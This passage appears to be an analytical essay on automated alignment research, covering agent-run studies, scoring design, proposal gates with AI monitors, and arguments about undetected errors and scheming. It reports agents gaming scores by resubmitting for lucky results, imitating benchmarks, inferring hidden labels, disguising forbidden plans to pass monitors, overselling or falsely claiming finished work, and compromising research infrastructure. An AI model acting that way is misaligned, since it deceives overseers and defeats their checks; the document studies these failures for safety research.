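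Designer-written code would have blocked more, but no list of methods stops an agent from picking lucky seeds. Even if the list has one entry, the agent can run that method 100 times and report the best result, so the overseer needs a held-out test. Whether an agent can infer labels from the scorer depends on what it can submit and what it receives in return, not on the research idea. An overseer can prevent this by having a separate program make the predictions from the trained model, so that the agent never handles them.

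A list would also have kept the agents from using most of the ideas that led to the higher scores. People tuned the four published methods for a week and reached only 0.23, though agents might have tuned them better.

Anthropic detected and disqualified the hacked entries on the maths and programming tasks, and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Logs and code help people do this, as they did in the audit of The AI Scientist. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges with human experts on 50 research runs. The judge that read only the transcript found 64% of the failures the experts had marked, while the one that could also open the code, logs and data found 81%.

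### Transfer to new tasks and a larger model

The researchers took two of the agents' best methods for chat and applied them to the maths and programming tasks. They let themselves adjust settings but not add or remove parts of a method.

| Method | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below zero |

The best method carried over to both tasks, and its score of 0.47 on programming was still double the human baseline. This is the strongest evidence that the agents found something more than a quirk of the chat data. The second method relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much less accurate for programs than for maths. With this method, the student ended up worse than its teacher on programming.

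Testing on data of a different kind from the training set does not always expose a shortcut. Each task already had a second test set of this kind, which for maths used problems from a well-known competition. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and programming data also passed these tests, presumably because both sets contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets.

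A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system was less successful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the one that used Bayes' rule to correct the teacher's labels and had a PGR of 0.78. The agents' strongest methods may therefore never have been tested at this scale.

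Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the base model's weak preferences between answers. In the earlier calculation, if the model gives A a probability of only 0.51 instead of 0.7, the corrected probability is 0.41, so the teacher's label stands. The researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's preferences, and suspect that a better one might work. The failed trial means that a high score on small models is weak evidence about production systems, though a single trial does not show that the agents' methods can't work in large models.

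### Designing evaluations and understanding the methods

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from "proposing and executing ideas to designing evals" (evaluations). At $22 an hour, agents can try many ideas, and Anthropic suggests that this volume may make up for a lack of research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. People would then spend more time choosing metrics and datasets that agents can optimise without exploiting them.

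This is convincing for problems with a clear score. The experiment also shows that such a score is hard to design, since specialists trying to prevent cheating missed four kinds of it. Many alignment problems have no comparable score, and when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open research questions without one, experts rejected both resulting papers. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to judge such problems, but those methods would have to transfer more reliably than the ones in this study.

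The researchers also worry about what they call "alien science", methods that work but that people can't follow. So far they have been able to understand the agents' ideas, in much less time than it would have taken to invent them. The length and complexity of the agents' code rose at first, then levelled off while the PGR continued to improve.

They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to produce methods people can understand. This would make people's sense of understanding part of the score. An agent could then learn to write explanations that sound clear but don't describe what its code does, so a reviewer would still have to check the explanation against the code.

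## Restricting what an alignment research agent may propose

Wen and colleagues restricted their agents' methods only in small development runs, so they could not say how much a narrower hypothesis space hurts results. In a second study, which Anthropic released in August 2026, Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods that correct ten known failures in small language models. For one failure, sycophancy, they repeated the search under three different restrictions. The best unrestricted method closed 26.4% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the best methods under the three restrictions closed 18.7%, 6.0% and 4.5%.

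### The task and the score

Sycophancy means giving in to a user's stated belief when it is false. The other failures include deception, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. All ten have public benchmarks, so the work is easier to check than the tasks discussed in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), where an agent's errors may get past human judges.

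For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with two to seven billion parameters. Other agents had surveyed the literature and written up known methods as recipes. An agent would read the survey and the current leaderboard, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and send it to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result and code for the others to use.

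Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the gap the method had closed, much like the performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong study but with a perfect score of 1 as the ceiling:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. Suppose a method closes 64%, 27% and 8% of the gap on three benchmarks. Its overall score is

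(0.64 × 0.27 × 0.08)^(1/3) = 0.24

or 24%, while the ordinary average would be 33%. If the method had no effect on the third benchmark, the ordinary average would still be about 30%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore has to improve every benchmark, and its worst result counts heavily.

In the first release of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. These figures are slightly too high because each is the highest of many noisy measurements.

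### The capability check and the hidden benchmark

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, so the scoring program also gave each trained model 300 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions to follow. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

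This check is lenient. If the original model follows the instructions in 160 of the 200 prompts (80%), its interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. A trained model that follows them in only 136 (68%) has an interval that reaches up to about 74.5%, so it just passes despite losing 12 points. In the study's main runs, the chosen methods reduced instruction-following for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The first release said the methods preserved general capability, and Chen and colleagues later changed this to "largely preserving".

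Reward hacking is another risk. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden tests was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark for each failure in files that the agents' programs had no permission to read. Each hidden benchmark tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a new setting. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the text it is processing, the hidden benchmark used a model that operates software tools.

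The top-ranked method for each failure beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, which made those scores a less independent test of the chosen methods. So they also tested the methods with Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The chosen methods improved on the original model for almost every failure and conversation length.

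### The proposal gate

Before training anything, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" that described the method, its motivation, the data and the settings, and cited at least five earlier works. One example proposes asking the model a question, adding a rebuttal such as "Are you sure?", and training the model to prefer a reply that keeps its answer over one that gives in. The mini-paper contained no results, and the system stored it under a permanent identifier and published it unchanged with the score, so an agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards.

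Two AI monitors then decided whether the method could run. The first read the code and rejected any method that copied the behaviour of the agent or another frontier model, used benchmark data, or had a larger model write training examples. The second compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if they differed in substance or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. The scoring program accepted only the exact code that the monitors had approved. The self-building laboratory used digital fingerprints for the same purpose.

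A gate like this works only as well as its monitors do. The first monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed the same problems they did. Neither monitor judged whether a method was a good idea.

Mini-papers are also meant to help people follow the research, which can be difficult. The research group Arcadia Impact reports in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* that its agents' descriptions of their own work became harder to understand as each run went on. One title referred to "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". A description that includes every important detail, as the second monitor required, can still be unclear. A reader of the post suggested that the agent submit only written instructions and that a separate agent build the method from them. Vague instructions would then lead to a poor score, although instructions that another AI can follow may still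 confuse a person.

### Three narrower method spaces

A training method combines a dataset with an objective, which determines what the training rewards. To find out which matters more, Chen and colleagues restricted the agent's choice of one or both and repeated the sycophancy search on the same model, Qwen3.5-2B. A program checked each proposal before training began and rejected any method outside the permitted space.

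- Supervised fine-tuning with public data only. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. The agents could mix public datasets and select examples from them, but could not change the examples or write new ones.
- Supervised fine-tuning with free data. The agents could also build examples from templates or have Qwen3.5-2B generate them.
- Supervised fine-tuning plus a KL term, with free data. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The added term penalises differences between the model in training and a frozen copy of the original.

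All three spaces excluded reinforcement learning, preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and activation steering (pushing a model's internal activations in a chosen direction). The spaces are designer-fixed, but no one could list their contents, because even the narrowest allows an enormous number of selections from public data.

| What the agents could use | Best score in the full run | Best score after 150 methods |
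|---|---|---|
| Any method the main rules allowed | 26.4% | 23.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus a KL term, free data | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, free data | 4.5% | 2.9% |

### Why the objective mattered more than the data

Freedom over the data did not help by itself. The free-data space included every method in the public-data space, so its best method was at least as good. The agents with free data still finished lower, although they proposed more methods than the agents in any other run. They may have searched the larger space less well, or the small difference may be due to chance. Adding the KL term, by contrast, recovered about two thirds of the difference between 4.5% and 26.4%.

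A simplified example shows how a KL term can reduce sycophancy. Suppose that the original model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. When a user insists that the answer is Sydney, the model in training gives Canberra only 0.3 and Sydney 0.7. The divergence between the two is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 0.53

It falls to zero when the user's insistence no longer changes the probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning on the answer "Canberra" would instead push that answer's probability towards 1, however unsure the original model was.

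Chen and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning "cannot express this" whatever data it uses. That is probably too strong. If the frozen model answers the neutral question many times and the agent trains on all of those answers, the average training loss is

average loss = KL divergence + a constant

where training has no effect on the constant. An agent with free data could therefore have approximated this form of the KL term through its choice of examples. It would have needed many samples to convey what the KL term provides in one step, and each method had only about 30 minutes of training. The restriction may have limited what the agents could achieve in that time more than what they could express.

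The rest of the difference came mainly from activation steering, which 74% of the methods in the unrestricted run used. The winning method in that run steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the original to imitate the copy.

The results for individual benchmarks show where the restrictions hurt performance. The first benchmark tests whether a model's feedback on work depends on how the user feels about it. The second uses forum posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The third tests whether a model changes its answers to match the user's belief. Chen and colleagues report how much of the gap was closed on the first two, and the value for the third follows from the overall score.

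| What the agents could use | Feedback | Personal conflicts | Answers (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method the main rules allowed | 67.7% | 33.3% | about 8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus a KL term, free data | 61.9% | 12.9% | about 8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 41.0% | 1.5% | about 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, free data | 37.0% | 1.1% | about 2% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone achieved a lot on the feedback benchmark and almost nothing on the other two. The geometric mean heavily penalizes such low scores, so the unrestricted result is nearly six times as high as the one with free data. With an ordinary average, the scores would be about 36% and 13%, a ratio of less than three. The loss from the restrictions therefore depends partly on how the scores are combined, and it would be much smaller for an overseer who cared mainly about honest feedback.

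### How strong the evidence is

The comparison covers one failure and one small model, with a single run under each restriction. A separate set of sycophancy runs gives some idea of how much chance matters. These runs left the choice of methods open but took away some of the agents' resources. After 150 methods, the best scores were:

- 23.3% with everything available
- 17.1% when the agents could not see one another's results
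- 20.7% without the internet or the literature survey
- 29.4% with the survey but without the internet

Losing internet access probably did not make the agents better at research, since Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than these differences. The 16.5% for the space with the KL term is close to this range, so its shortfall could be due to chance. The 6.0% and 2.9% for supervised fine-tuning alone are much lower, so chance is a less likely explanation for them.

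The researchers did not run the hidden benchmark or Petri on the winners from the restricted runs. Nobody knows, then, how much worse those models would behave in new situations. Tests on two other failures suggest that the score is an imperfect guide. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
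| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved most of the improvement, so a method with a moderately lower score might behave about as well as the winner. But the method near the bottom for deception made the model worse despite its positive score, so a score of 4.5% might not represent any real improvement.

### Cheating, and what the restrictions did about it

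After the main runs, AI monitors read the agents' logs, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. The categories overlap:

- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted essentially the same method in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10 cases, an agent created training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8 cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the proposal gate.

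Only one of these methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The researchers reported none of them as a winner. Agents also could no longer infer hidden labels from the scorer, as the earlier weak-to-strong agents had, because they now submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions.

The counts for each failure in Chen and colleagues' first release confirm that all 1,601 methods come from the ten main runs. The researchers published no cheating figures for the three restricted runs. They measured how much the restrictions reduced performance but not whether the restrictions made the agents safer.

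The categories suggest the benefit would have been small. Restricting the objective would not have prevented any of the three kinds of cheating. The public-data rule would have stopped agents from writing imitations of a benchmark, but they could still have searched for a public dataset that resembled it.

The 2.4% also includes only what the monitors caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models. Resubmission has been much more common in other setups. In one of Arcadia Impact's runs, several agents had to improve a blog post that a language model graded. They soon noticed that the grades were noisy, and all ended up submitting the same text repeatedly. When the researchers intervened, the agents seemed to prioritise their original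 instruction to maximise the score.

### An agent that could only write data

Chen and colleagues also tested a restricted agent on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than the model it was correcting, scoring 156 against 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not propose new training methods. The researchers chose this restriction to keep each trial quick and cheap, not to make the agent safer.

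Petri graded the results on all ten failures together. The researchers rejected a solution if it made any of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

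The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because production training has to deal with many problems besides these ten. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same audit that determined its final score, with no hidden test afterwards.

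### Why the cost differed

Restricting proposals to data seems to have hurt the results only a little in the Opus 4.8 test but a great deal in the sycophancy search. However, nobody ran the Opus 4.8 test without the restriction. The 72% came from a different training process, so it is not an estimate of what Sonnet 5 could have achieved with a free choice of methods. Its result with that freedom might have been 66% or 90%.

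The clearest reason for a difference is that limiting agents to supervised fine-tuning took away their usual approach to sycophancy but not to the other problems. In the unrestricted sycophancy run, 98% of the methods used self-distillation to train the model on its own less sycophantic outputs, the kind of objective that a KL term makes possible. For hallucination, deception, prompt injection and privacy violations, supervised fine-tuning was the main technique in 88% to 96% of the methods.

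The winning method for deception closed 82% of the gap using only supervised fine-tuning. It trained the model on its own answers to plain questions, and paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts so that the model would learn to correct only the false ones. The free-data restriction would have allowed this method unchanged, so it might not have lowered the deception score at all, even though it cut the sycophancy score by more than 80%.

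In the Opus 4.8 test, the researchers picked the training method themselves and may have picked one that suited the task. The model probably matters too. A large model that has already seen some alignment training may need only a few examples to bring out behaviour it has partly learned, whereas a model with two billion parameters has learned less of that behaviour and writes poorer examples for itself. The study did not test either explanation.

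The scoring may also have been more forgiving than a plain geometric mean, which is zero if a method has no effect on even one failure. In similar runs on two open models, Chen and colleagues multiplied the share of failures that improved by the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on those failures. Under this formula, a method that closes half the gap on nine failures and has no effect on a tenth scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

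These results suggest that an overseer could choose a restriction by first letting agents search freely in a sandbox, seeing which methods they rely on, and building the permitted space around those. The risk is that the overseer fixes the space too early. For jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, the agents began mostly with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, when it started to score better. An overseer who had fixed the space after the first few hours would have blocked the switch.

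### A filter for unusual ideas

A narrower space doesn't always lower the score. In two further runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, the gate accepted a proposal only if a language model with web search rated it above 60 out of 100 for how much it would surprise a researcher who knew the literature. Agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit. The gate excluded most conventional methods, but the best score was higher than in the ordinary run for sycophancy and about the same for power seeking.

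On Petri, the unusual method was much safer than the ordinary winner for power seeking. For sycophancy, it was less safe than the ordinary winner and only slightly safer than the original model. An overseer who looked only at the benchmark scores would have concluded that the filter helped most with sycophancy. One run for each type of failure is too little evidence to recommend such a filter, but it does show that agents can find competitive methods unlike those they usually propose.

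### Human ideas as starting points

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people chose, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was not equal, because the people could not test or revise their ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method were both based on training the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gives without pressure.

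Thirty new runs each started from one of these ideas, and in thirty others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. The instructions described the human idea as "the starting point and the thing to beat, not a cage", so these runs tested the effect of guiding agents rather than restricting them.

A larger test on jailbreaks compared teams of five agents given no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each agent, with seven runs of each kind. Different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for a shared idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally popular families of method. The teams without human ideas finished slightly higher.

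This result conflicts with the earlier weak-to-strong study, in which the team with starting directions did better. The newer result is more reliable because it comes from many runs instead of one per condition. But its agents also ran on a newer model and began with a detailed literature survey, which may have made human directions less useful.

### Narrowing the score instead of the methods

Scoring agents on a single benchmark had a much clearer effect than most of the changes to the search. One team could choose any method against prompt injection but saw only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on another, and on a third it made the model worse (−11.9%). The method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark with software tools, so testing on that hidden benchmark alone could have made it look more general than it was.

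In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, each of three eight-agent teams had one benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winners changed the average score on three unseen benchmarks by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents as many benchmarks as possible. The single-benchmark teams could use the same wide range of methods as everyone else, but this did not produce general improvements when they were scored on only one benchmark.

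Scoring methods on a single benchmark also rewards unhelpful behaviour, because a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing almost everything. Some of the rejected methods produced models that complied with only 6% of harmless requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

The same check had a large effect in a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The model with the highest safety score reached 48.0% but failed the check because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed reached 21.6%, which was still the better outcome because the safety score did not measure helpfulness. Unlike the restrictions on sycophancy methods, the check applied only to the resulting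 models, so the agents could propose and train anything.

Agents can also pass such a check by luck if they try often enough. In a similar search on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the researchers scored 227 submissions. The winning submission passed the refusal check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale, which is well within the measurement noise.

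## Plans to let agents set the questions and measures of alignment research

In both of Anthropic's studies, people chose the problem and how to score results, and the agents chose the methods. Proponents of automated alignment research want to hand over more of the work as agents improve, until agents also decide which questions to study and how to measure progress. The question and the scorer would then be as open as the hypothesis space, so an overseer could no longer count on a fixed test to catch a bad idea.

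### A smaller goal than aligning a superintelligence

People may not be able to work out on their own how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested aiming first for an AI that can do alignment research, which he called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, uses the term for AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build an automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years (AXRP, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

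Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who could build the superintelligence without help could also build the MVP. Aiming for the MVP therefore works wherever the human-only route works, and perhaps also where people could build the MVP but not the superintelligence. This is a good argument for choosing the MVP as a target, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach it. Carlsmith lists several ways to fail, including research that nobody can evaluate, agents that sabotage the work, and too little time or money.

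An alignment MVP could still work under supervision. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the later point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Before then, people could check the agents' work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, though how well this works depends on their ability to find problems.

### How the measures pass from people to agents

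Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute describe a staged version of the plan, based on proposals by Leike, Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026). Agent N and human researchers study how to align the next model, Agent N+1. They then make an overall safety assessment by estimating, from all the evidence, the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which joins the research on Agent N+2.

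| Part of the research | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | People set them | Agents propose them; people steer broadly and allocate resources |
| Experiments | Agents run them and optimise for the chosen measures | Agents run them |
| Measures of success | People choose them | Agents invent new ones |
| Safety assessment | People assemble it | Agents increasingly assemble it; people evaluate it |

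In the later stage, agents would come up with whole approaches, such as weak-to-strong generalisation, and with measures, such as the performance gap recovered. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body that reviews the results of a grant. Letting agents write the measures matters most for oversight, because a flawed measure spoils every project that optimises for it, rather than the single result that a flawed method would spoil.

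The companies are still in the early stage. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. But little of the agents' output went to high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided when to stop. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

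OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) says this system could set its own research questions. OpenAI says only that it would work under human supervision, so it is unclear how much of the agenda the system would control. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) expects people to end up reading the results of experiments that AIs have run and reviewing reports that AIs have written, much as in the later stage of the table.

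Leike, now at Anthropic, is more hopeful. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that Claude writes almost all of the alignment team's research code, runs most standard experiments by itself and has passed the team's interview for brainstorming research ideas. Leike therefore thinks that an automated alignment researcher is "in sight" and will emerge from many small improvements to existing models.

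### The argument that errors will go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the staged plan could lead developers to deploy a dangerous AI in the sincere belief that it is safe. Their argument does not need scheming agents, which covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. They assume that the first agent isn't scheming, although it may still cheat on individual tasks. They also set aside the possibility that the research finds no solution, since the developers would then know that they had failed. The argument has five premises:

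1. The research has to produce a safety assessment that shows low risk and is also calibrated, so that risks it puts at 1% turn out to be real about 1% of the time.
2. Producing the assessment involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. Agents' errors on these tasks will be harder to find than human errors.
4. Trial and error may not correct them, because a single false assessment could lead to catastrophe.
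5. Human approval is therefore an inadequate training signal, and the alternatives have unsolved problems.

The second premise relies on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether they are met. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to judge. For example, few people can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost everyone can recognise one. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which people tend to approve wrong answers.

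At least three tasks in alignment research require judgement. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence with related weaknesses, and decide which lines of research deserve more effort. Even work that looks well defined involves judgement. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide what to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the response.

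Carlsmith instead divides research by how it can be evaluated. Some research only has to make a number go up. In "normal science", such as biology, there is no single number, but researchers can test ideas by experiment, and mathematicians can check theirs formally. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, can't be checked in either way. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in normal science, which people have a good record of judging, and is correspondingly optimistic about automating it.

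Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, so the two views differ mainly on how much of that conceptual work people would need AI to do before they could build a trustworthy automated researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of it themselves.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors could be worse:

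- Optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Alien mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is taking a test. A human researcher would probably not do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
- Correlated research. Copies of one model share weights, training data and biases.
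- Volume. Agents can produce far more papers than people can review carefully, with more hidden connections between them.
- Arguments beyond human understanding. A method for aligning a superintelligence might depend on concepts that people can't follow.

To see how optimisation pressure works, suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. Now suppose training removes exactly the kinds of error they found, so that on the next project the agent makes 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The reviewers find only 9 and miss 41. To them, the agent's work appears to have improved by 82%, but the number of errors they miss has fallen by only 18%.

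Training helped in this example, but much less than it appears to have. The claim that agents' research could contain more undetected errors than human research also depends on one of the other reasons, such as greater volume or mistakes that reviewers don't expect.

Current models do make errors of the relevant kind. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These errors are evidence that models trained on human approval learn to make poor work look good. But because people noticed all of them, they provide little evidence of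 how often such errors go unnoticed.

### Why trial and error may not correct them

Science has recovered from many errors of judgement. In the 19th century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. They abandoned this idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Errors are harder to correct where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone discovers the error in the alignment research that cleared it.

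So far, trial and error has worked fairly well. Leike recounts that early versions of Claude Opus 4 were unusually deceptive and that Anthropic corrected most of this before release. For Opus 4.5, researchers traced much of the model's awareness of being tested to one dataset. After they removed it, the model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. These corrections depended on people reading and understanding what the models did, which Leike expects to become impossible on many tasks as models improve.

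The fourth premise is therefore a prediction, and its truth depends on how the first serious failure happens. A false assessment causes a catastrophe only if the AI is misaligned and the remaining safeguards also fail. If misaligned models usually reveal their misalignment through small failures first, developers will have time to learn. They would get no such warning from an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to do great harm. Neither side can yet show which is more likely.

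### Ten findings with one flaw

Correct papers can also together support a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten findings each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is, the chance is 10%. Even if there is only a 1% chance that a single flaw invalidates all ten, the chance that all are wrong is at least 1%, a hundred million times the independent figure.

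Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the "persona selection model", which is roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model could play. If the theory is wrong, none of the papers still supports the conclusion that the agent is not scheming.

A calculation shows how much this can change a safety assessment. Suppose that Agent N+1 is equally likely beforehand to be safe or scheming. If a paper's assumption is true, its experiment gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe agents and 30% of scheming ones. If the assumption is false, the experiment can't distinguish the two and gives a reassuring result 90% of the time for both. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. After n reassuring papers, the odds that the agent is safe are

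separate assumptions: [0.9 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9)]ⁿ = 2.5ⁿ

one shared assumption: 1 / [0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ]

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if each paper has its own assumption | Chance of scheming if all papers share one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |

If all the papers share an assumption that researchers think has a 10% chance of being false, the odds can never exceed 10 to 1, even after a thousand papers. Reducing that doubt to 1% raises the limit to 100 to 1. One good test of the assumption can therefore be worth more than any number of further papers that rely on it.

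Checking the papers in pairs may not reveal that their errors are connected. Suppose that papers A and B are each wrong with a probability of one half, independently, and that paper C is wrong whenever A and B are both wrong or both right. The errors in any two papers are then independent, but all three papers are wrong a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent. The connections can also change suddenly. For example, many papers may safely assume that a model can't manipulate its own training until a more capable model learns how.

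Correlated errors can lower the risk. The staged plan also needs a correct assessment of every generation of agents. If ten assessments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 40% when the errors are independent, but only 5% when a single flaw causes them all. A shared flaw increases the risk when an overseer expects one finding to make up for the mistakes in another.

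### Would a fixed hypothesis space help?

Some shared assumptions would be easier to find if designers fixed the hypothesis space. If agents had to choose each paper's explanations from a list of twenty, a reviewer could read the list, ask what was missing and record which papers relied on which entry. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a related tool from safety engineering, as possibly useful. These networks diagram how the probability of each claim depends on the others, but they cover only the connections that someone has thought to include.

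If a list of hypotheses omits the true explanation, every paper that relies on the list shares that flaw. For example, a list might include several reasons why a model answers honestly in tests but omit the possibility that the model recognises the tests and behaves differently elsewhere. Every honest answer will then support something on the list, so ten papers can agree and all be wrong. The results for 11 metabolites seemed to confirm Adam's hypothesis about BCY1 for the same reason.

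An agent that generates hypotheses freely can propose an explanation that a fixed list omits. But models' ideas tend to converge, so ten agents may all miss the same explanation, and reviewers have no list to check for the omission.

Dividing the research between groups with different starting assumptions would probably help more. In the calculation above, ten papers with one shared assumption leave a 9% chance of scheming. Two groups of five papers, each with its own assumption, leave about 1%. Some groups could work from lists written by different specialists, and others could search freely. The benefit depends on the assumptions being independent, which is again a matter of judgement.

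### Starting with problems that have a score

One response is to automate only research that has a reliable measure. Leike notes that several areas already have one. Researchers can score weak-to-strong methods by how much of the performance gap they recover, production models by automated audits, and safeguards against misbehaving agents by automated attacks. In other areas, they could write a scoring guide and revise it until agents find it hard to exploit.

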